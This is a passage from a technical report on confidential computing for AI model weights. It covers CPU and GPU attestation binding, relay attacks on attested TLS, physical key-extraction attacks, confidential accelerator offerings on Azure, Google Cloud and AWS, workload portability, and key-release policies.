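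Model owners can already use some of Apple's method. A model owner controls the key service, which can make the checks that the iPhone makes for Apple. The owner can require its own signature on every disk image and, where the evidence identifies the processor, keep a list of approved machines. On Google's TDX machines, Intel's registers and Google's vTPM both record the boot, so a key service could require the two records to agree. This is weaker than Apple's arrangement because the vTPM is Google's own software, but it would still stop an attacker who had forged only Intel's signature.

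### Google's own service takes the opposite approach

Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for Google's users with far fewer suppliers. The launch post, Google's *Private AI Compute*, describes "one seamless Google stack" built on Google's TPUs. According to the technical brief, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the general-purpose servers run in confidential VMs on AMD SEV-SNP, the models run on a hardened TPU platform, and Titan is the root of trust. In the version described in the brief, Google compared each server's attestation with internal reference values. The machines Google runs for Apple use Intel processors instead of AMD's.

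The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, though the AMD platform was outside the review's scope. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the system protects strongly against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data, for example by making its central authorisation system approve a modified server. The reviewers consider some trust of this kind unavoidable. The chip that runs a model has to see the data, so its maker could always build in a hidden way to extract them, and the cryptography that would prevent this is far too slow for modern AI. The same argument applies to Apple's servers, where NVIDIA makes the GPU. Attestation therefore cannot fully prove NVIDIA's statement that "not even the system's builders" can look at users' data.

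*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has since published a tamper-proof record of its server software, which devices can check before they send anything. Google also plans to store users' context between sessions, encrypted with keys that only their devices hold. These changes make secret modifications harder, but there is still no independent vendor to vouch for the TPU. To run the service on another company's hardware, Google would have to replace the AI chip, the root of trust and the reference values, and it has little reason to try because it owns the data centres.

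## Can a verifier tell that the CPU and GPU belong to one machine?

Suppose a model owner rents a GPU server in Frankfurt. Its CPU is genuine, but the operator has altered the software in the confidential VM to use a GPU whose protection is switched off. The operator also has a GPU in Dublin in protected mode. When the owner asks for evidence, the operator sends authentic reports from the Frankfurt CPU and the Dublin GPU. A verifier that checks the GPU and the CPU's hardware and firmware, but not the VM's software, will accept both. The key service then releases the key, and the weights go to the unprotected GPU in Frankfurt.

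Giving both machines the same nonce doesn't prevent this. It proves only that both reports are new, and the operator can forward the nonce to both Dublin and Frankfurt. A time limit wouldn't help much either, since a message travels between the two cities in a small fraction of a second.

The owner needs proof of binding, meaning that the GPU in the attestation report is the one to which the attested VM sends its data. Binding does not prove that both are in the same physical machine. If the VM's unaltered software encrypted data for a GPU in Dublin, only that GPU could read the data, but an owner who must keep model weights in Germany would still object.

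### The chain that joins them

The GPU's report does not appear to show that the GPU and CPU belong to one machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, describes the report as a set of measurements plus a block that identifies the firmware and driver versions.

That description doesn't identify the VM that the GPU serves, so the link has to come from the CPU's side. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers on confidential machines, therefore treats the CPU as the trust anchor for GPU attestation.

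The full chain has four steps, and each relies on a different company's code:

| Step | Whose code or keys it relies on |
|---|---|
| The CPU's evidence records the guest software, including the GPU driver and the program that collects evidence | AMD or Intel, plus the cloud's firmware, paravisor or vTPM |
| The driver checks the GPU's certificates and opens an encrypted session with it | NVIDIA, for both the driver and the GPU's firmware |
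| The collecting program puts a hash of the GPU's key in the CPU's signed report | Whoever wrote that program, with AMD or Intel signing the report |
| The verifier checks both reports and confirms that the hash matches | Whoever runs the verifier |

The hash goes in the 64 bytes that the guest can choose. The same field may also have to cover the nonce and the key for delivering secrets, so the guest combines them, for example:

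report data = hash(nonce, key for delivering secrets, attestation key of every GPU)

The verifier needs the exact inputs to the hash and their order. Azure's report data also cover the vTPM's keys, so a check written for an on-premises server would need changes to work on Azure.

The hash is only as reliable as the software that wrote it. The altered software in Frankfurt could vouch for the Dublin GPU, much as the malicious operating system in Scopelliti and colleagues' attack vouched for the attacker's key, and the hash would match. To detect this, the verifier has to compare the guest's measurements with the owner's list at every layer from the firmware up to the driver and the collecting program. If the owner can verify only the firmware, a matching hash does not prove that the CPU and GPU belong to one machine.

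Sources also differ on what happens if the GPU fails its check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the GPU as releasing its session keys only after attestation succeeds. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the user chooses whether to move the GPU into its ready state after a successful check. An owner should assume that the guest makes this decision and build an image that will not use a GPU that has not passed its check.

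### Two verdicts in one token

Intel Trust Authority's combined token shows that a CPU and a GPU each passed attestation. To confirm that the two are joined, a key service needs a verifier that also compares the GPU's evidence with the hash in the CPU's report, a step that the draft by Kostal and colleagues leaves undefined.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes Targon, a service from Manifold Labs that rents out GPU servers owned by anonymous providers. Software in each VM collects NVIDIA's report and details of the machine, then embeds them in the user data of the TDX quote, presumably as a hash, since that field holds only 64 bytes. Manifold's key service sends the quote to Intel, then itself checks Intel's token, the guest's measurements and NVIDIA's report. Manifold's own code therefore links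 the CPU and GPU evidence.

Targon repeats this check about every 72 minutes with a new nonce. At startup, however, it checks only the TDX measurements, and the key service releases the disk key at that point. A model owner using a similar design should use a separate key for the weights and release it only after the joint check.

In Schambach and colleagues' system, a measured kernel module requests GPU attestation from the driver, and the system then submits the VM and GPU reports to one service. *C8s* includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for the whole machine. Both approaches are more promising than two unrelated requests, but a combined report proves that the CPU and GPU are bound together only if the CPU's signature covers the GPU's evidence and the verifier checks the software that added it.

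### Relay attacks on attested TLS

The connection between the owner and the VM has a similar problem, which researchers have studied in more detail. TLS is the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, and attested TLS adds evidence about the server's hardware and software so that a client can check the machine before sending it secrets. In a relay attack, the client checks evidence from a genuine machine but is connected to a different one. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned that evidence might describe a machine other than the one at the end of the connection.

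In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) examined two protocols that send attestation evidence in place of a normal server certificate. The evidence identifies the software but not whose server is running it, so an attacker can divert the client to a different server.

A second paper, *Intra-handshake.fail*, by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, shows that relay attacks remain even after a fix for diversion. The ESORICS 2026 security conference accepted it. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, summarise the results in an Internet-Draft. The researchers used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the TLS handshake, when the two sides agree on keys:

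1. The client's TLS nonce.
2. A separate nonce for attestation.
3. An early exporter, a value derived near the start of the handshake.
4. The server's public key.
5. The attestation nonce and the early exporter.
6. The attestation nonce and the server's public key.
7. The attestation nonce, the early exporter and the server's public key.

None of them stopped a relay, because the link between the evidence and the secret keys protecting that particular connection failed. The client can be sure that a sound machine exists somewhere, but not that it is the machine receiving the data.

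#### How serious the flaw is

CVE-2026-33697, published on 26 March 2026, records the flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential AI platform. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697*, in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The severity score is 7.5 out of 10, but OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) also rates the attack as complex and requiring local access. The attacker first needs the server's private TLS key, which a working TEE should protect.

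Sardar and colleagues answer that such a key can also leak through faulty software or weak random numbers. They cite a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poor random values while reporting success. They acknowledge that this fault doesn't show that any particular attested TLS product is broken.

Their draft gives this picture of the affected products in September 2026:

| Product | Response |
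|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published an advisory in March and later changed how it binds evidence |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's test implementation | The project archived the code in July |
| Privasys | Published advisories in September and moved attestation to after the handshake |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory in July, but remained vulnerable |
| Meta's AI service | Remained vulnerable |

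SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's service as Private Processing for WhatsApp. One of the affected IETF drafts was withdrawn by its authors in July.

The draft counts 14 published vulnerability records, which overstates how widespread the problem is. Three describe the same Cocos AI flaw, and seven come from Privasys. One of the critical records for Contrast concerns substituted software images, which is a different fault from the relay.

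Oina and Miladinovic report in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI now has "Level 2" binding, which in Sardar's terms ties the evidence to the keys that encrypt the handshake. Level 3 would tie it to the keys that encrypt the application's data. Sardar and colleagues doubt that attestation during the handshake can achieve Level 3 on its own, and recommend attesting after the handshake instead.

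In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that one way of binding evidence to a connection has failed but the hardware's root of trust has not. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the distinction is fair. Key services also rely less on TLS if they encrypt the weights' key directly to a public key in the evidence, although a leak of the matching private key would defeat them too.

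The result still matters for GPUs because the certificate that CENSUS used to join its CPU and GPU checks is a similar link. Sardar's team did not test that arrangement, but if the certificate's private key leaked, the GPU's evidence could come from another machine.

### What physical attacks on the CPU mean for the GPU

The whole chain depends on the assumption that nobody can forge the CPU's report. Researchers have broken that assumption by attacking the hardware directly. *πCreds* (2026) notes that attackers can extract attestation keys through memory interposition (placing a device between the processor and its memory), and that this "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an Internet-Draft, links diversion attacks to the published attacks TEE.fail, WireTap and BadRAM.

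An attacker with a CPU's attestation key can sign a false report that the owner's approved software is running and include the hash of any GPU's key. A genuine GPU elsewhere supplies the other half of the evidence, and the verifier finds that the two halves match. The GPU's signature is valid, but it doesn't show whether the confidential VM exists.

Better protection on the GPU does not solve this. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's B100 encrypts the GPU's memory and NVLink traffic, which the H100 does not. That makes the GPU harder to attack, but if the CPU's report is false, the weights can go to an ordinary computer without reaching the GPU.

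The key can come from any machine the verifier accepts. A verifier that accepts every genuine Intel processor will accept a key extracted from one in somebody's workshop, even if the owner rents only from a well-guarded data centre. Checking for security updates may not help. The comparison by Sardar and colleagues lists no CVE for either TEE.fail or WireTap, so a verifier that relies on published vulnerabilities could miss both.

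Chipmakers' security guarantees generally exclude physical attacks like these. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticises AMD, Intel and NVIDIA for promoting the technology for remote sites where physical access is a major threat without making such exclusions prominent. The exclusion matters especially for Targon, because its anonymous providers own the machines and can open them. Schambach and colleagues also assume an attacker who can probe memory, and the chipmakers' guarantees may not cover such an attacker.

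### Proof of identity and location

A verifier can limit the damage from a stolen key by accepting only known machines. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) proposes identifying them by the Protected Platform Identifier (PPID), a value unique to each Intel CPU. The cloud would publish a list of its processors' PPIDs, and a customer would check that the PPID in the evidence was on the list. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the machine belonged to an approved cloud without revealing which one.

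This check would work differently on each platform. AMD has its own chip identifier, but reports signed with its cloud-specific keys omit it. A VM that moves to another host also gets a new PPID, so the verifier must be told about the move or attest the machine again. The cloud provider must also keep the list honestly and physically secure its data centers, so the verifier has to trust the provider for the protection that the chip doesn't offer.

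*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, which may use several kinds of TEE. If the organisation's buildings are secure, this prevents an attacker from diverting a client to a machine the attacker can physically tamper with. Apple's hardware ledger serves a similar purpose for one service.

Neither the PPID nor an organisation's endorsement of the server proves which GPU is attached. An operator could publish a list in which each line gives a CPU identifier with the identities of, say, its eight GPUs. The verifier would then reject the Frankfurt and Dublin reports because their CPU and GPU are not on the same line. The list should identify each GPU by its device identity certificate rather than its attestation key, because the GPU derives that key partly from its firmware and a firmware update can change it. The operator would also have to amend the list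 whenever a technician replaced a GPU.

Proof of location is weaker. Targon records the IP address from which a VM first attests and refuses later requests from any other address. This makes it harder to copy a VM to another site, but an IP address identifies only a network connection, and the operator can forward traffic through it from elsewhere. If the address changes for any reason, the VM becomes permanently inaccessible and the provider has to request a new VM.

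### Direct device assignment

With direct device assignment, the CPU's trusted firmware helps admit the GPU into the VM's protected environment, so the GPU can access the VM's protected memory directly. The industry standard for this is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

This should make binding stronger, because the CPU's trusted firmware takes part in the connection and the verifier no longer relies only on what the guest reports. It could also improve speed by removing the shared buffer that the CPU and GPU now use. But the CPU, GPU, host software and cloud all have to support it, and the verifier still needs evidence of which GPU the CPU admitted. A forged CPU report could also misidentify that GPU.

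### Binding evidence to each session

TLSLatch, which Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, introduced, deals with the connection between the client and the VM. A server normally has a long-term key that proves its identity, and creates a fresh key for each connection. Many attested TLS designs tie the evidence to the long-term key. The team describes the resulting risk roughly as follows:

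service's identity key + key named in the evidence + ordinary computer → successful relay

If one key does both jobs, an attacker has to steal only that key. TLSLatch ties the evidence to the fresh key for the current connection and holds back the client's data until the check passes, so stealing the long-term key is not enough.

TLSLatch needs no changes to the application or its TLS software. In tests on CSV, a confidential VM technology from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon, one-kilobyte requests finished 57 to 66 percent sooner than with a design that wraps one encrypted connection inside another. TLSLatch's performance on AMD and Intel machines is still unknown.

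The analysis of TLSLatch assumes that attackers can't forge evidence, so an extracted CPU key would defeat the protection. An attacker could also succeed with the service's identity key and access to a genuine machine that the client's policy accepts. Restricting the policy to known machines would make that harder, which is a good reason to combine the two remedies. TLSLatch does not cover the link to the GPU, where the model owner still needs measured software or direct device assignment.

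### A public test with mixed evidence

Most of this disagreement could be settled by experiment. An independent laboratory could set up two GPU servers in different buildings and send evidence from them to verifiers from Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and to Trustee and Veraison, wherever they support the hardware. The useful cases would be:

| Evidence | Correct result |
|---|---|
| CPU and GPUs from the same server, with approved software | Accept |
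| CPU from one server and GPU from the other, with the same nonce | Reject |
| The same mixture, with altered guest software vouching for the distant GPU | Reject |
| Seven GPUs from one server and one from the other | Reject |
| Matching evidence relayed through a different connection | Reject before releasing a key |

The test must include the matching case, because otherwise a verifier that refused everything would get a perfect score. The laboratory should repeat the test on AMD and Intel CPUs and on at least two clouds, and publish the policies, the evidence and the resulting tokens. It would also need to test the key service, since a correct verdict protects nothing if the service releases keys regardless of it. A separate trial, under controlled conditions, could use a deliberately compromised test key to find out which verifiers reject a machine that isn't on the owner's list.

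## Can the same workload run on another vendor's chips and drivers?

Few combinations of CPU and accelerator are available to rent for that test. Microsoft and Google rent confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs attached, and Google has announced a confidential version of its own AI chip, the TPU. The table shows the options as of 5 December 2026 and includes some well-known accelerators for which the three big clouds appear to document no confidential mode.

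| Cloud | Accelerator | CPU technology | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure (NCCads H100 v5) | One NVIDIA H100 | AMD SEV-SNP | Generally available; preview from November 2023 |
| Google Cloud (A3 High) | One NVIDIA H100 | Intel TDX | Generally available since 31 July 2025 |
| Google Cloud (G4) | One NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | AMD SEV | Generally available since 7 August 2026 |
| Google Cloud (TPU 8tx) | Google TPU | AMD SEV | Announced 9 November 2026 |
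| AWS | NVIDIA GPUs | – | No confidential mode documented |
| AWS | Trainium, AWS's own AI chip | – | No confidential mode documented |
| Azure, Google Cloud and AWS | AMD Instinct, Intel Gaudi | – | No confidential mode documented |

Azure offered confidential GPU machines first. Microsoft's *Preview* (2023) invited customers to sign up for the H100 machines, and Su's *Now in General Availability* later announced the full release. Microsoft still lists only that one family of confidential GPU machines. The dates for Google's two GPU machines come from Google Cloud's release notes.

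The gap at AWS matters because of AWS's size. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the company had built the world's largest fleet of NVIDIA GPUs and would add 2 million more in two years. Garman gave "enhanced security through Nitro" as a reason to rent them from AWS. But Nitro is AWS's own system, and none of the AWS machines that offer AMD's SEV-SNP have GPUs. On 1 December, Buck (2026) announced in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* that AWS customers could rent Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest platform. NVIDIA has advertised confidential computing as a feature of Vera Rubin, but a tenant can't use it until the cloud provider switches it on and explains how to check it.

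AMD and Intel make the CPUs in every confidential machine in the table, but none of their own accelerators appear there. The CPU's protection does not extend to an accelerator, even one from the same maker.

### A new GPU can bring a new CPU

An owner who starts with Google's H100 machine might later want to move to G4, which has a GPU from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, the owner must select TDX for the H100 machine and SEV for G4. The owner would therefore have to replace much of the attestation policy, even though the cloud and the GPU maker stay the same.

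The most serious change is in who signs the CPU's evidence. On the H100 machine, Intel's hardware signs it. For AMD machines, Google Cloud documents how to get a report from AMD's security processor only for VMs that use SEV-SNP, and G4 uses plain SEV. The documented source of evidence on G4 is therefore Google's own vTPM, so an owner who requires a chipmaker's signature might have to drop the requirement or stay on the H100. One early customer seems to have understood G4 differently. Lugani and Narjala quote the chief executive of Vertebrae, who chose G4 and said the company needed hardware-signed attestation for both the CPU and the GPU. An owner with the same need should ask Google for a sample of G4's CPU evidence before moving.

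The guest image changes too. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* recommends Ubuntu 22.04 for the H100 machine and Ubuntu 24.04 for G4, and Google does not officially support other images with the confidential H100, even those that work with TDX. The owner must therefore build, measure and approve a new image. The location may also change. When G4 was in preview, Google offered it in 35 zones and the confidential H100 in three, and only us-east5-a had both.

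Moving to another cloud also changes part of the evidence, even if the GPU stays the same. An H100 comes with SEV-SNP on Azure and with TDX on Google Cloud. The RTX PRO 6000 comes with an AMD CPU on Google Cloud, while Microsoft pairs it with an Intel CPU in a preview series that is not on Azure's confidential list. No two confidential machines in the table have both the same accelerator and the same CPU technology, so every move between them changes the CPU evidence, the accelerator evidence or both.

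### NVIDIA's matching set of versions

An NVIDIA GPU passes attestation only if several layers of software fit together. In a cloud, no single party controls them all:

| Layer | Who usually chooses it | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Guest kernel | The owner, from images that the cloud supports | Stop the VM from starting in confidential mode or fetching the CPU's evidence |
| NVIDIA driver | The owner | Alter the GPU's measurements and those of the disk image |
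| GPU boot firmware (VBIOS) | The cloud | Alter the GPU's measurements |
| Protected mode | The cloud | Leave the GPU unprotected |
| Reference values | NVIDIA | Decide which versions can pass |

Upgrading the guest operating system can break remote attestation. In July 2025, Google Cloud warned that remote attestation on SEV-SNP and TDX did not work with SLES 15 SP7 or Ubuntu 25.04, and told customers to use earlier versions. An owner who had already upgraded would have had a running VM but could not have used remote attestation to verify it.

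The protected mode on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs has three settings: off, on, and a developer setting that runs the same software but lets debugging tools inspect the GPU. A model works in all three, so a successful test run does not show that the GPU is protecting the weights. The key service has to check the setting in the attestation result.

The driver's role is less obvious. CENSUS found that the GPU's report does not measure the driver. But the driver loads firmware onto the GPU when it starts, and the report does cover that firmware, so a different driver version can produce different measurements. The check then works like this:

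1. The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the GPU's evidence.
2. It looks up NVIDIA's reference values for exactly those versions.
3. It checks NVIDIA's signature on the reference values.
4. It compares each measurement with the approved value.

An unlisted version fails at step 2, even if the GPU is genuine and the software harmless, because the verifier has no reference values to compare the measurements with. This could easily happen at a site with no internet connection if an engineer installs a new driver before anyone updates the stored values.

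The mismatch in measurement record 9 on Google's machines is a failure at step 4. The verifier has the right list, but one value on it differs from the GPU's. Google Cloud says that it and NVIDIA are working on a fix. A full stop and restart clears the error without changing any version, so the machine was probably running the approved software all along, but a key service still has to refuse it while the mismatch lasts. Google's instructions for creating a confidential H100 machine list only the Spot model, under which Google can reclaim a machine when it needs the capacity, so an owner who stops one to clear the error may have to wait to get it back.

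Routine updates cause more work than these faults. Installing a security fix for the driver changes the disk image, which changes the CPU's evidence. Before the new machine contacts the key service, the owner has to approve a new image measurement on the CPU side and a new driver version on the GPU side. Allowing any properly signed driver, as Google's recommended Secure Boot setting does, would avoid this. But an old driver with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an owner of valuable weights also needs a rule about which versions to accept.

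The cloud provider can also change the VBIOS without asking the owner. Google's confidential GPU machines do not support live migration, which moves a running VM to another host during maintenance. After maintenance the VM must restart, possibly on a GPU with newer firmware, and pass every check before it receives the key.

### How data reaches the accelerator

The H100 receives data as encrypted copies through a buffer shared with the host. Microsoft described much the same arrangement for an earlier trial with NVIDIA's A100, in which the driver and the GPU exchanged the keys.

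This slows every transfer but helps portability. The CPU's firmware isn't involved in the exchange and doesn't need GPU-specific code, so NVIDIA could support the same H100 on both AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs without waiting for either company to change its chips.

Direct assignment removes the extra copying, but the CPU, the GPU and the host all have to support it. AMD supports it from fifth-generation EPYC processors onward, Intel from Xeon 6 and NVIDIA from Blackwell. Azure combines an H100 with a fourth-generation EPYC processor, both of which are too old. Microsoft presented the underlying standard, TDISP, as one of its hardware advances in November 2025, but has not yet listed a confidential GPU machine that uses it.

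Google's G4 has a CPU and a GPU from the right generations for direct assignment, but AMD's form of it builds on SEV-SNP, and G4 uses plain SEV. Lugani and Narjala write that data on G4 is encrypted as it travels between the CPU and the GPU, which sounds like the older method.

### Google's confidential TPU

The TPU 8tx may be the first rented accelerator to use something like direct assignment. Google announced it in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Google designed it for regulated companies and governments that want to run proprietary models on sensitive data.

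TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* gives the fullest account of how AMD's CPU extends the protected environment to the TPUs. The CPU checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. AMD says that prompts, weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU, and that the hardware isolates them while the TPU is working. Google claims that the protection barely reduces performance.

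A model owner can't yet verify much of this. TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished, and that in mid-November Google's documentation still said customers could not attach TPUs to Confidential VMs. AMD calls the CPU technology SEV, but it also uses that name for the whole family, so it's unclear whether the machines use SEV-SNP. An owner would also want to know what the TPU signs, who publishes its approved firmware values, and whether the protection covers the links between TPUs.

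Confidentiality can change which CPU a machine uses. Google's ordinary eighth-generation TPUs use Axion, Google's own Arm-based processor, as their host, while the 8tx uses AMD processors. Google has not explained why, but TechRadar points out that Google's list of confidential machines contains only AMD and Intel hosts. Gibson (2026), in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*, reports that AMD presents compatibility with x86 software as a benefit. This compatibility helps an owner moving from a GPU server, but an owner already using Axion-hosted TPUs would have to rebuild any host programs compiled for Arm to gain confidentiality.

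A Google executive told reporters that selected customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres. Oracle also plans to offer TPUs on its cloud, though it isn't clear whether these will include the 8tx. That would let an owner move a workload to another data centre, and perhaps another operator, without changing the chip. The owner would still depend on Google for the TPU and on AMD for the CPU.

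### One GPU or several

Every confidential GPU machine in the table has exactly one GPU, which limits the models it can hold. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes if each parameter uses 16 bits:

70 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

Azure's H100 has 94 gigabytes of memory, according to Microsoft, and the RTX PRO 6000 has 96. Compressing each parameter to 8 bits shrinks a 140-gigabyte model to 70 gigabytes, which fits on either GPU with some room for users' requests. Models several times larger will not fit on one of these GPUs even at 8 bits.

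Google Cloud does not support clusters of confidential GPU machines, so renting several doesn't help with a workload that spans more than one. Microsoft says it will work with hardware partners on confidential computing across several GPUs.

NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight Hopper GPUs, in which one confidential VM takes all eight GPUs and the switches that connect them. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic between GPUs, so the owner has to trust that nobody will tap the connections inside the server. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the traffic between GPUs as well. On either generation, a verifier must check every GPU, and in Protected PCIe mode it must also check the switches, so a policy written for a single GPU has to be changed.

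An organisation with its own servers can use these modes, and Apple's arrangement with Google shows that a very large customer can get Blackwell GPUs with TDX on non-standard terms. But an ordinary tenant can't get a machine suitable for running a frontier-sized model from the standard confidential GPU offerings of Azure or Google Cloud. For such a model, it is too early to ask whether the policy would move from one cloud to the other.

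Small models can run without a GPU. Microsoft reports that customers already run small and medium-sized models on CPU-only confidential VMs, and Intel's newer processors include AMX, a set of instructions that speeds up the arithmetic. A CPU-only workload doesn't depend on a GPU's driver, firmware or reference values. It can also run in more places, since Azure offered its newer AMD confidential VMs in 57 regions by June 2026. The model will usually run more slowly on a CPU, but an owner could keep a CPU version as a fallback in case the GPU version failed attestation.

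### The ordinary cost of moving a model

Moving an AI model to another vendor's accelerator takes work even when confidentiality isn't required. NVIDIA's GPUs run programs written for CUDA, its software platform. AMD's equivalent is ROCm, and TPU programs go through the XLA compiler. Common frameworks such as PyTorch hide many of these differences, so a standard model may need few changes, but a model server with CUDA code hand-written for speed may need months of work. The model's weights are easy to move because they are numbers, although a compressed format designed for one chip may run badly on another.

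Confidentiality adds little to the work of porting code. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* says that most AI workloads need no code changes to run on its confidential H100s, and Microsoft said the same of Azure's when the preview began. Both companies were selling the product, but the claim is plausible because the driver handles the encryption without involving the model server.

A team can separate ordinary porting work from the work that confidentiality adds by moving the model in two stages. In the first, the team runs the model on the new accelerator with protection off, using test weights that aren't sensitive. Any fixes needed at this stage are ordinary porting work. In the second, the team turns protection on and repeats the test. The remaining work, such as approving a new image, reading new evidence and rewriting the release policy, comes from confidentiality.

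| Move | Ordinary porting | Extra work for confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| H100 on Azure to H100 on Google Cloud | Small | New CPU evidence, image and policy |
| H100 to RTX PRO 6000 on Google Cloud | Small to moderate | New CPU evidence, image and GPU reference values |
| NVIDIA GPU to TPU 8tx | Large | New evidence for the accelerator, in a format not yet public |
| NVIDIA GPU to AMD Instinct | Moderate to large | No documented confidential machine to move to |

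These sizes are rough judgements, and a heavily tuned model server would increase the first two. The last row is the most worrying, because a company can pay engineers to rewrite CUDA code for ROCm, but they can't add a protected mode to a rented GPU. The GPU half of a confidential workload is therefore more locked in to NVIDIA than the usual complaint about CUDA suggests.

### Whether common interfaces are solving the CPU side

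People who work on Linux could fairly object that much of this trouble is temporary. The kernel now has a common interface for requesting evidence from the CPU, and it works in the same way on AMD and Intel machines. A program creates a folder in a special file system and then uses three files:

```
inblob     the program writes up to 64 bytes here, such as a hash
outblob    the program reads the signed report here
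provider   the program reads the type of report, such as "sev_guest" or "tdx_guest"
```

The program that puts a hash of the GPU's key in the CPU's report no longer needs separate code for each chipmaker. The rest of the guest can also be the same, as in NVIDIA's reference guest, which runs unmodified on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. Kernel developers are also adding shared code for direct assignment, so a GPU that follows TDISP should eventually work with either company's CPUs.

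This saves work, but mostly for the guest. `outblob` still contains an AMD report or an Intel quote, and the verifier has to know which measurements to expect in it. Suzaki found that on Azure the guest has to go through the vTPM because it can't request a report directly from the chip, so the common interface doesn't help there. TDISP likewise standardises how a CPU admits a device, but each device's maker still decides what its firmware measurements mean.

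Even the shared part depends on how each Linux distribution packages it. Debian 12 can't attest on Google's SEV-SNP machines because it lacks the necessary device package. On Google's newer Ubuntu images, the module for TDX comes in a separate package that the owner may have to install. An owner who tested on one image could move to another with the same kernel interface and find a required package missing.

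In October 2025, Google updated the firmware on its SEV-SNP machines, and they began to produce version 4 of AMD's attestation report. Google Cloud warned that programs written for version 3 might break, even though the customer had changed neither the cloud nor the chip. Workload owners who used the open-source library go-sev-guest could fix the problem by upgrading it, while those who had written their own code had to go back to AMD's specification. Shared libraries can absorb this kind of change for CPUs because AMD and Intel both have confidential machines in wide use. NVIDIA is still the only GPU maker whose confidential product the big clouds rent out, so owners can't test a common design against a second GPU maker's evidence.

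## Can the key to the weights be released on another cloud?

A workload that passes attestation on a second cloud still can't serve requests until it gets the key to the weights. The encrypted weights are easy to copy there, but the key is harder to move because cloud key services are designed to stop keys from leaving.

Envelope encryption avoids this problem by using two layers of keys. The owner encrypts the weights once with a random data key, then encrypts that data key separately under a key in each cloud's key service:

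```
encrypted weights = Encrypt(data key, weights)
copy for Azure    = Encrypt(Azure key, data key)
copy for Google   = Encrypt(Google key, data key)
copy for AWS      = Encrypt(AWS key, data key)
```

The weights may take up hundreds of gigabytes, but each copy of the data key is less than a kilobyte, so adding a cloud means making one more small file. AWS sample code, which GitLink mirrors, uses the same two layers. AWS's key service checks the machine and then decrypts a key, which a web server uses to decrypt data.

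However, any one of these copies is enough to open the weights, so a serious mistake in any of the three policies could expose them. If each policy had an independent 1 percent chance of containing such a mistake, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. Leaving a cloud is also harder than joining one, because the owner can delete that cloud's copy but can't take the data key back from anyone who has already obtained it.

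### One rule written for three clouds

Take a simple rule: release the key only to this container, on genuine hardware, with debugging off.

#### Azure

Azure Key Vault compares a release policy with the claims in an Azure Attestation token. For Azure Container Instances, which can run containers inside small confidential VMs, the rule looks like this:

```
{ "version": "1.0.0",
  "anyOf": [ {
    "authority": "<address of the Azure Attestation service>",
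    "allOf": [
      { "claim": "x-ms-sevsnpvm-hostdata", "equals": "<hash of container policy>" },
      { "claim": "x-ms-attestation-type", "equals": "sevsnpvm" },
      { "claim": "x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable", "equals": false },
      { "claim": "x-ms-compliance-status", "equals": "azure-compliant-uvm" }
    ] } ] }
```

The first claim identifies the container indirectly. According to Microsoft's *Attestation in Confidential containers on Azure Container Instances*, this claim holds the hash of a policy that the VM enforces, and nobody can change the policy while the VM is running. The container example in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes the other three claims but doesn't test for debugging, so an owner who copied it would have to add that test.

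If a claim is missing from the token, Key Vault treats the condition as failed, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*. A misspelt claim name therefore blocks the key's release.

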